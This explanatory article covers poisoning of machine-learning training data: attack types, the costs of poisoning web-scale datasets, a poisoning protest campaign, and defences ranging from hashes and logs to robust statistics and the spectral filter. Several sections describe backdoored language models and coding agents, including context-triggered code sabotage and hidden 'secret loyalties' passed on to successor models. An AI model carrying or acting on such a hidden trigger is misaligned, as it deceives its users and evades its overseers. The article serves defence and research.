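# Defending learning algorithms against poisoned training data

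## How training data is poisoned and where a defence can act

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. A developer collects the examples, called training data, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) until the outputs fit the examples. Much of this data comes from strangers, through web pages, uploaded files, product ratings and clicks. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this dependence by inserting or altering training examples to change what the model learns. These are called poisoned examples, and the share of the training data that the attacker controls is the corruption fraction, ε.

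The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later ones targeted image classifiers and language models. Attackers have since tried to poison working products. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning.

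Poisoning changes a model during training, whereas input attacks target a finished model. A spammer who misspells a drug's name to get past a filter doesn't change the filter, but one who poisons the filter changes how it treats other people's mail too. Poisoning by definition requires access to the training data, which *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes as unnecessary for input attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that "poisoning" can also mean tampering with the documents a finished language model looks up, or with its stored memory. Such tampering does not change the model's parameters, and defending the training data does not prevent it.

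### Why each example pulls on the result

Training needs a measure of error. For a single example with input x and correct answer y (its label), the loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on it. The learning objective, the quantity that training minimises, is usually the average loss over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, which changes nothing essential. Once an attacker controls a fraction ε of the examples, the average splits in two:

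L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poisoned(θ)

The attacker chooses the data in the second term, and nothing in the formula marks that data as suspect. An algorithm that works correctly will therefore move away from the best parameters for the clean data wherever a small rise in the first term brings a larger fall in the second. Wang and Luan (2026) similarly write in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that, under poisoning, the ordinary procedure of minimising average loss ends up optimising a malicious objective.

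The influence one example can have depends on the loss. Suppose we estimate a single number from 100 measurements by minimising the average squared distance, which gives the mean. Raising one measurement by 1,000 raises the mean by 10, and raising it by a million raises the mean by 10,000. One false value can therefore move the mean by any amount, even though it has only a hundredth of the weight. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, the minimiser is the median, and the same tampering moves it only a place or so along the sorted list, however extreme the false value. Both estimates minimise an average, but an example's influence grows with its distance from the rest only when the loss is squared distance.

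Classifiers have the same weakness in a less obvious form. A common loss for a linear classifier, with labels +1 and −1, is max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx), which is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin. For any other example, the size of the gradient with respect to θ is proportional to the size of x, so an extreme input has more influence on the model than a moderate one. Capping each example's influence helps, but many small influences in the same direction still add up.

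### Three aims, in one spam filter

Consider a mail provider whose users press a button to report spam or to rescue a legitimate message from the junk folder. Each week the provider retrains its spam classifier on everyone's reports. The setting resembles the one that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, examined in 2008, in which an organisation periodically retrained the open-source filter SpamBayes on all the mail its users received. (They had no report button, and backdoors came into the literature only later.)

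An attacker may aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. For example, a spammer sends junk mail full of everyday words. Users report it, the classifier learns to associate those words with spam, and legitimate mail starts going to the junk folder. Eventually people switch the filter off and see all the spam again, which is what the spammer wanted. NIST observes that a developer who monitors the usual accuracy figures will normally notice this kind of damage, though perhaps only after the model is in use.

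A narrower aim is an error on one chosen input, or targeted poisoning. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a client never to see a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the client spam that mentions the competitor's name and products. SpamBayes does not minimise an average loss. It counts words, which makes the effect easy to follow. Before smoothing, the spam score of a word w is

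P(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h the share of legitimate messages that do. Take an invented mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, in which the competitor's name occurs in 10 spam and 90 legitimate messages. Its score is 0.10. After 100 poisoned messages, just under 1% of the enlarged set, the score is about 0.55. Words that the contractor left out keep almost exactly the scores they had, so the filter's overall accuracy hardly registers the change.

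The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In the spam case, the attacker might open several accounts, send them messages containing an odd phrase, and mark each message as legitimate. The classifier learns to associate the phrase with legitimate mail. Months later, the attacker puts the phrase into real spam. Triggers in other kinds of data include a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a pair of sunglasses on a face, or a style of writing. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, these test inputs all contain the trigger.

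According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. The attacker must present a trigger to the trained model, which behaves normally for everyone else. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how well training pipelines resist backdoors, assumes that the attacker controls only part of the data and wants the model to keep its normal accuracy, since nobody would deploy a model that failed its tests. A developer who checks accuracy on ordinary mail will therefore not find the backdoor, because ordinary mail does not contain the trigger phrase.

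### What the attacker can touch

Attackers with the same aim may have different kinds of access to the training data. Some can add data, for example by opening an account and sending mail. Some can change labels, which is called label flipping. A user who reports a rival's newsletters as spam does this, changing the labels but not the messages. Others can change inputs while the labels stay correct, which is called clean-label poisoning.

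In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can't choose the labels, which limits the attack but also defeats the most natural check, verifying that the labels are correct. The contractor's messages really are spam, and the users who report them are right, so an auditor who reread every message would find no label to correct. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case. Anyone may submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service, and antivirus tools then assign the label, so the attacker chooses the file but not its label.

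Poisoning more data is also harder, because platforms moderate what their users post and data collectors may limit how much they take from a single source. *Mithridates* assumes that the resources an attacker needs are roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. This is why most research assumes a small poisoned fraction ε, commonly 1% or 5%. Some papers measure ε against the clean examples and others against the whole set, which makes little difference at these sizes. Mathematics partly determines how large ε can be before no learner could cope.

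### Four places to intervene

A defence can first act when data is collected. A developer can keep records of provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The developer can also remove duplicates, restrict who may write to the dataset, and limit how much any one source contributes. The mail provider could similarly verify accounts and limit how many reports it counts from each. For data downloaded from the web, NIST recommends that the publisher of a dataset also publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. The downloader can compare hashes to detect whether someone has bought an expired web address and replaced the content there. A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since publication, but not that it was clean when published.

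The defender can next filter the data, removing examples judged suspicious before training. The reasoning is that poisoned data must differ from clean data somehow, or it would not change the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the general procedure. The defender fits an anomaly detector to the whole dataset, scores how unusual each example is, discards those above a threshold (say, the most unusual 5% of each class), and trains on the rest as usual. The detector might measure an example's distance from its class average or from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Either way, the defender has to fit it to data that already contains the poison, because nobody yet knows which examples are clean. Nelson and colleagues proposed a filter that instead tests how each message affects a classifier trained with it, and rejects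 any that does substantial harm.

The defender can also change the training procedure. A robust objective is a training objective or rule that limits how far any small part of the data can move the result, as the median does for a list of numbers. In one version, the algorithm repeatedly sets aside the examples with the highest loss and minimises the average loss over the rest. In another, the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. If the mail provider split its accounts into 50 groups, an attacker with accounts in two of them would influence at most two votes. Trimming high-loss examples resembles filtering, since both discard data. But a filter selects examples once, before training and by its own criterion, while trimming repeats the selection as the model changes and uses the loss that training already minimises.

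Last, the defender can inspect the trained model. For a word-counting spam filter, that could mean reading the list of phrases with the strongest scores. A neural network has no such list, so some methods search for a small pattern that would push many different inputs into the same class, on the theory that such a pattern is probably a trigger. Others look for abnormal parameters, or retrain the model on trusted data to remove any effects of the poisoning. Cinà and colleagues also include in this group methods that screen inputs once the model is in use, which may catch the trigger.

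Research effort is very uneven across these points. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on the trained model and about a third work during training, while defences applied before training are rare. They think this neglects the more effective stages. Some of the imbalance has a practical cause, because a company that downloads a finished model has never seen the training data and can only inspect the model. Conversely, a company that sends its data to an outside training service can filter the data, but it may get back a model that it can only query.

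### Noise, malice and the adaptive attack

Poisoned data can do far more harm than the same number of random mistakes, which all large datasets contain. In the invented mailbox, suppose users press the wrong button at random on 1% of the 10,000 messages. About 100 labels are then wrong, as many as the contractor's poisoned messages, but the errors are spread evenly across all words and go in both directions. They raise the score of the competitor's name from 0.10 to only about 0.11, whereas the contractor's 100 planned messages raise it to 0.55.

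An attacker can also make poisoned examples harder to detect by placing them close to one another. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings, which tend to lie far from everything else. Clustered poisoned examples each have near neighbours, so a detector that looks for isolated points passes the entire cluster, as Koh and colleagues explain.

A defence should be tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Stopping an attack that predates the defence is weak evidence that the defence works, because the attacker had no reason to avoid it. If a mail provider starts discarding unusually long messages, for example, the next spammer will send short ones. Koh and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker looks for the poisoned examples that most increase the model's error while still passing the filter.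 They also assume that the attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and the test set, which is more than most real attackers would know. They are deliberately pessimistic because a defence that works only while its design is secret may fail as soon as the design leaks.

Practice falls short of this standard. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defences they reviewed had considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The five attacks researchers used most often for testing all dated from 2021 or earlier. Even a careful adaptive test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples, so within that limit it would cover the other attacks too. But NIST notes that most protections in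 use are based on experiments and may fail against techniques nobody has tried.

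## Poisoning and its prevention outside the laboratory

Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker already controls some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get that control and what it would cost.

Carlini and colleagues first studied large public datasets of captioned images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers of these datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. The image at an address can change after the list is published. Owners only lease their domains, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and serve a different picture. They call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

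An attacker could have taken control of images in these datasets cheaply by buying expired domains. LAION-400M lists the addresses of about 408 million images, 0.71% of which were on expired domains. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the dataset, and for $60 a year, 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. Older lists had decayed further, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of faces. New lists were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day of its release.

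Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download images from that domain. The researchers tested this by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets, serving no images, and logging the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset. They still recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

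Researchers tested the effect of poisoning on their own machines, where it could harm nobody. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and left every caption unchanged. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the wrong label they intended 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get an image classed as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

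Attackers can poison training data through Wikipedia because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. If someone vandalises a page just before the snapshot program copies it, the vandalism stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that well-timed edits would have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

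The researchers also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain method, by searching two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, which has 3.3 million images, when they compared images by appearance. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains held at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

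### Fixes, and what they cost

Dataset publishers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image, which lets downloaders discard any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted publishers, six datasets were updated with hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But hashes protect only users who check them, and nearly all the scripts people used to download FaceScrub did not check the hashes it already had. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

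Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because websites routinely resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

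For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them if copying took 24 hours. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Wikimedia, which runs the encyclopedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither random ordering nor a delay would stop an edit that looks valid to a human moderator.

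A general crawl of the web is harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites. This rule is more like a robust objective than a filter, because it limits what any one site can contribute without judging whether a particular page looks suspicious.

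### Poisoning as protest

Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a public campaign to poison training data that a group of activists began in January 2026. The group asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, where the programs that collect training data will find them. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group says on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous insider told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. This is indiscriminate poisoning, as described in the previous section, because the group wants models to get worse at everything.

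Within days of Poison Fountain's launch, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily remove the material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) counted 46,000 followers on the Reddit forum r/poison in August, seven months after its creation. This following isn't evidence that the project has damaged any model. Establishing that would require finding Poison Fountain's code in a model's training data and showing that the model would have done better without it. Outsiders can rarely do either, because they can't see the training data.

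Most of the successes credited to such campaigns look like tampering with the documents a finished model looks up, rather than with its training data. AdNews reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who posted an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. A day is very little time to retrain and release a large model, so the chatbots had probably found the page through web search, even though Schneier's title refers to training data.

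### The supply chain of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software. A company can make one by downloading an existing model and training it further on a dataset that someone else has published. This further training is called post-training. It follows pretraining, the first and much larger training run on general text. An attacker could tamper with either the model or the dataset before the company downloads it.

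*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. Microsoft's summary of the report describes what such files can do, which is evidence that the attack is feasible but not that an attacker has used it on a customer.

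Two other cases that might be mistaken for incidents were demonstrations. Also in November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. That attack needs no poisoned data, so even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal it, though Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained models to repair security flaws correctly in ordinary projects. In code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the same models also inserted a harmless line that printed "Hacked", but a real attacker could have made them insert something worse. The trigger was the context as a whole, which the models recognised from file paths and coding style,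 so a defender had no secret word to search for.

In *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, Kovacs (2026) reports a November attack on people who build agents, in which two releases of a Microsoft software package contained code that stole login credentials for cloud services. The headline uses the word "poisoned", but the attackers had not touched any training data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code hidden in a model file. But a backdoor that a model has learned consists of ordinary parameters and contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

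### Why so few known cases

None of these events is a confirmed case in which poisoned training data harmed a deployed model, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. The lack of known cases doesn't show that poisoning is rare, because a successful backdoor has no noticeable effect until someone supplies the trigger, and even then the victim may take the harmful output for an ordinary mistake.

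The lack of reported backdoors in deployed models is weak evidence that none exist if each backdoor is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 deployed models contain backdoors and each backdoor has a 2% chance of discovery. The chance that nobody discovers any of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If no backdoors existed, the chance of discovering none would be 100%, which is only about one and a half times as high. If each of the 20 backdoors had a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of missing them all would be about one in a million, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence against their existence.

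Indiscriminate poisoning is easier to notice than a backdoor, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence that sabotage on the scale Poison Fountain aims for has not happened than that backdoors have not been planted. Searching the data is more informative than waiting for a model to misbehave, because changes to files and their ownership are visible whether or not anyone uses the trigger. The search by Carlini and colleagues is the best evidence here that attackers have not been active, but it covered only two datasets and one method of attack.

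Poisoning attacks may also be rare because criminals have easier options. A criminal who can steal passwords through a software package, or mislead a chatbot with a web page, has less reason to poison a training set and wait months for the result. If so, poisoning could become more common as the easier routes close. The number of documents needed is no obstacle. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites a study in which 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

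### Signatures and logs

Hashes alone don't protect against an attacker who breaks into a publisher's website, because the attacker can replace both the data and the list of hashes so that they still match. The publisher can guard against this by adding a digital signature to the list, using a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker who doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a changed list.

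A signature fails if the attacker steals the key or works for the publisher. The attacker could then send a poisoned list to one customer and a clean list to everyone else, both with valid signatures. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend public logs, modelled on those for website security certificates. If the publisher must enter each list in the log, a customer can check that others received the same one. In a simple tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old record breaks the chain from that point on.

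A developer can keep an internal log that records every batch of training data, its source and the people who changed it. If a backdoor is discovered later, investigators can trace which data might have caused it and which other models were trained on that data. The log won't show that a batch is poisoned, though, because a malicious contributor can submit poisoned examples under a real name and the entry will still be complete and accurate.

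NIST recommends hashes, the simplest of these controls, but researchers have asked for more. Vasilios Mavroudis told Fortune (2025) that AI companies should treat data the way manufacturers treat their supply chains, by checking sources more closely, filtering more heavily and running stronger tests after training.

### Planning with and without a record of the data

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) examines how much a complete record would help. The research organisation calls it a rough note. It considers attackers far stronger than someone who buys expired domains, including hostile governments, employees of the AI company and misaligned AI systems. Forethought worries most about a secret loyalty, a hidden goal of advancing one person's interests, which a future model that does AI research could pass on to its successors.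 The loyalty might operate all the time or only after a trigger. Forethought thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research.

The note distinguishes three situations by the security measures a company has in place.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
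| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, the company can filter all the data before training and keep it to guide later audits, so an attacker has to write poisoned examples that look innocent. Forethought suggests experiments that give the attacker increasing help, such as the ability to insert large amounts of data, practise against the filter, and inspect the model partway through training. If practising lets the attacker beat the filter, the company could restrict who knows how it works. This might delay an attack, but it is in tension with the principle that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, particularly when the attacker may be an employee.

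Under Plan B, the record is missing, so the company cannot know whether it has examined all the data. It has to look for the backdoor in the finished model, usually without knowing the trigger. The company could plant several backdoors of its own and then train them out, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. It could also plant a master trigger that overrides all others and keep it in the model's input during use. A third option is to restrict what the model can do once deployed, so that an undetected backdoor causes less harm. These are ideas for experiments, and Forethought expects that Plan B will ultimately not be reliable enough.

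Forethought suspects that the leading companies are currently in the position of Plan C. An attacker there would probably train a disloyal model separately and substitute it for the real one, because that would be easier than poisoning. Better training methods can't prevent such a substitution. Forethought would nonetheless give about 55% of new research effort to Plan B and 40% to Plan A, partly because companies are most likely to be relying on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. It thinks Plan A will more likely than not be in place by the time the danger is catastrophic, since capable AI could speed up the engineering needed to track all the data.

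## How much corruption a learner can survive

An attacker who buys expired domains or opens fake accounts usually controls only a small part of a dataset. Learning theorists ask how much damage an attacker could do with a given share of the data, however they chose to corrupt it. Their answers are theorems, so they cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but each theorem depends on assumptions about the honest data.

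The simplest case is estimating an average. If a list has 95 honest values of 10 and 5 false values of 1,000, the mean is (95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000) / 100 = 59.5, almost six times the honest value, while the median is 10. The median stays at 10 however large the false values are, until they make up half the list.

Honest values usually vary, which lets the attacker move the median a little. Suppose the honest values follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and 5% of the list is false values placed above all of them. The median of the whole list then has 52.6% of the honest values below it, which makes it about 0.07 standard deviations too high. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the median's error on n Gaussian values as at most a constant times (1/√n + ε) standard deviations, where ε is the attacker's share of the data. Collecting more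 data shrinks the first term but doesn't remove the error the attacker causes if their share stays at 5%. No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

### Models of the attacker

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contaminated data in 1964. Each example comes from the mixture

P = (1 − ε) · D + ε · H

where D is the honest distribution and H is any distribution the attacker chooses. This attacker can add data but can't touch anyone else's, like a spammer who opens new accounts. Kamath also describes a stronger attacker, who inspects the complete honest dataset and then replaces any fraction ε of it.

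A common model for classifiers is malicious noise. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learner requests an example, it gets a clean one with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one of the attacker's choosing. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of clean examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power, but can replace only examples selected at random. In a harsher variant, nasty noise, the attacker reads the whole dataset first and picks which examples to corrupt. Someone who buys expired domains can take only addresses that have lapsed, which is closer to malicious noise, while an employee who can edit any record is closer to nasty noise.

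### A limit on every learner

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e once the malicious share of the training data reaches e/(1 + e). For an error of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical data but require different answers.

A version of the argument applies to the spam filter. Two candidate rules might disagree only about newsletters, which make up 10% of honest mail. Rule A treats them as legitimate and rule B treats them as spam. The learner receives 1,100 messages, of which 1,000 are honest. If rule A is correct, the honest messages include 100 newsletters labeled "legitimate", and the attacker adds 100 newsletters labeled "spam". If rule B is correct, the honest newsletters are labeled "spam" and the attacker adds 100 labeled "legitimate". The learner gets the same dataset either way, with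 100 newsletters under each label, so whichever rule it adopts will be wrong about 10% of honest mail in one of the two situations.

The attacker here controlled 100 messages out of 1,100. In general, the false newsletters balance the honest ones when ε = (1 − ε) · e, which gives ε = e/(1 + e). An attacker with a larger share can do at least as much harm, because they can behave honestly part of the time. More data and faster computers don't help, because the two situations stay identical at any dataset size.

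The limit applies to learners that produce a fixed rule. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that randomised rules can do better. In the newsletter example, a classifier that tossed a coin for each newsletter would get about half of them wrong, giving an overall error of 5%. A nasty attacker needs to corrupt a smaller share of the data. Given 1,000 honest messages, it can find the 100 newsletters and flip the labels on 50 of them, which balances the two labels by changing only 5% of the data. This matches a general result that Blanc and colleagues cite: the best error for a fixed rule is 2ε under nasty noise and ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise.

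The limit does not apply to random mistakes in the labels. Kearns and Li contrast it with earlier work by Angluin and Laird, who showed that for some kinds of rule a learner can reach any desired accuracy even if random errors make nearly half the labels wrong. Random errors still leave most labels correct on every kind of message.

### How close learners get to the limit

With enough data, a learner can tolerate a share of malicious examples within a constant factor of the limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Kearns and Li showed that this works when the malicious share is below e/4, where e is the target error, or 2.5% for a target of 10%. This is an ordinary case of minimising average loss, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. So minimising an average does not in itself make a learner vulnerable, provided the loss is capped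 and every example has equal weight.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally difficult because it can require trying every rule, and the number of rules usually grows exponentially with the number of features. Kearns and Li also gave a general way to make an efficient learner tolerate some malicious noise. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the modified learner can tolerate a share of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needed. For a learner that needed 10,000 examples, this is about 0.1%, far below what exhaustive search could tolerate.

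Nasty noise sometimes makes efficient learning harder than malicious noise does. Blanc and colleagues proved that if an efficient learner can handle malicious noise for every distribution of honest data, then an efficient learner also exists for the same rate of nasty noise, with at most about ε of additional error. This guarantee doesn't extend to learners that work only for one known distribution. For any ratio r, the researchers constructed a problem that an efficient learner can solve with some rate of malicious noise, but on which no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and uses problems constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't imply that a typical spam filter has this weakness. They also found that the tolerable rates of the two kinds of noise differ by at most a factor of two for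 a large class of algorithms that ignore contradictions. Adding the same message once as spam and once as legitimate doesn't change the output of such an algorithm.

### Median of means

The median resists false values but isn't always a good estimate of the mean. Suppose 90% of a shop's visitors spend nothing and 10% spend $100. The mean is $10 and the median is $0, even though no attacker has altered the data.

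Median of means combines the mean and the median. The analyst splits the data at random into equal batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. If the shop groups its visitors into batches of 20, a batch contains two buyers on average, and the median of the batch averages is $10 when there are many batches. Averaging within batches removes most of the skew that made the plain median inaccurate.

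The method is robust because one false value can spoil only one batch. In the list of 100 values with 5 false ones, 20 batches of 5 leave at least 15 batches untouched. Each untouched batch averages exactly 10, so the median is 10. When the honest data varies, the untouched batches are still a majority, so the median lies within the range of their averages. Guaranteeing that majority requires more than twice as many batches as false values, so each batch must have fewer than 1/(2ε) examples. That means fewer than 50 examples per batch at ε = 1% and fewer than 10 at 5%. Larger batches give more accurate averages, so a defender who prepares for more poison has to use smaller batches and gets a less accurate estimate.

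Nobody had established how good median of means is against such an attacker, except on Gaussian data, until de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*. They assumed only that the honest data has a finite standard deviation σ, and proved that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

σ · ( √(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε )

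No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor under the same assumption. The √ε term is much larger than the ε error that the median achieves on Gaussian data. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, it is 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.01.

A short example explains the square root. Let a fraction ε of honest values equal σ/√ε and the rest equal zero. The standard deviation is then about σ, and the mean is ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. An attacker who replaces the large values with zeros produces the same data as an honest source whose mean is zero. The analyst can't distinguish rare but genuine large values from an attack, so some error is inevitable.

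A defender can do better when extreme honest values are very rare, but median of means doesn't take full advantage of this. De Juan and Mazuelas found that its lasting error is of order ε^(2/3) on data whose tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's. A trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, achieves ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, these come to about 0.046 and 0.021, again before constants. For symmetric data, median of means reaches the optimal order ε. It also requires few assumptions about the data, which is useful when the analyst works with batches of losses or gradients instead of plain numbers, as in some methods for learning from demonstrations.

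### Why distance fails in high dimensions

A machine-learning example typically has thousands of features, so the average of a dataset is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the honest data has d features, each an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The deviations across features add up, so a typical honest example lies about √d from the average. With 10,000 features, that distance is about 100.

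A filter that discards points far from the rest has to keep points at distance 100, because nearly all the honest points are there. The honest points lie in all directions and mostly cancel out when averaged, but the attacker can put every poisoned point at distance 100 in the same direction. With ε = 1%, this moves the mean by 0.01 × 100, or one standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* explains that removing distant points can therefore leave an error of order ε√d.

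Taking the median of each feature separately still leaves an error that grows with the number of features, d. The attacker can shift each median by about ε, and the d shifts combine to a distance of ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has the same weakness. The error of the Tukey median, the point that is most central when viewed along every possible direction, doesn't grow with d. But computing it is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for more than a modest number of features.

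Kamath describes this as a dilemma in which, until 2016, every known method either took exponential time or had an error that grew with dimension. Two groups resolved it that year. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presents one group's methods, including the spectral filter. The last column below leaves out constants and the ordinary sampling error.

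| Estimator | Lasting error on Gaussian data | Practical for large d? | With ε = 1%, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove distant points, then average | ε√d | Yes | 1.0 |
| Median of each feature | ε√d | Yes | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | ε√d | Yes | 1.0 |
| Tukey median | ε | No | 0.01 |
| Spectral filter | ε√log(1/ε) | Yes | 0.02 |

### The spectral filter

The spectral filter relies on the extra variance that the attack creates. If a small share of points moves the mean noticeably, those points must lie far out in the direction of the shift, which increases the variance in that direction. In the example above, honest data has a variance of 1 in every direction. The poisoned 1% of points, all displaced by 100 in the same direction, raise the variance in that direction to about 100. Total distance from the centre doesn't distinguish the poisoned points from honest ones, but along this direction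 the poisoned points lie about 100 from the centre, while nearly all honest points lie within 4.

The algorithm starts by discarding any points too distant to be honest, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and their covariance matrix, which contains the variance along every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from the value expected for honest data. This is a standard eigenvector calculation.
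3. If the difference is no more than about ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cut-off with many more points beyond it than a Gaussian distribution would produce, and remove those points.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that such a cut-off always exists when the variance is too large, and that each round removes more poisoned points than clean ones. The data therefore gets cleaner each round, and the process must end.

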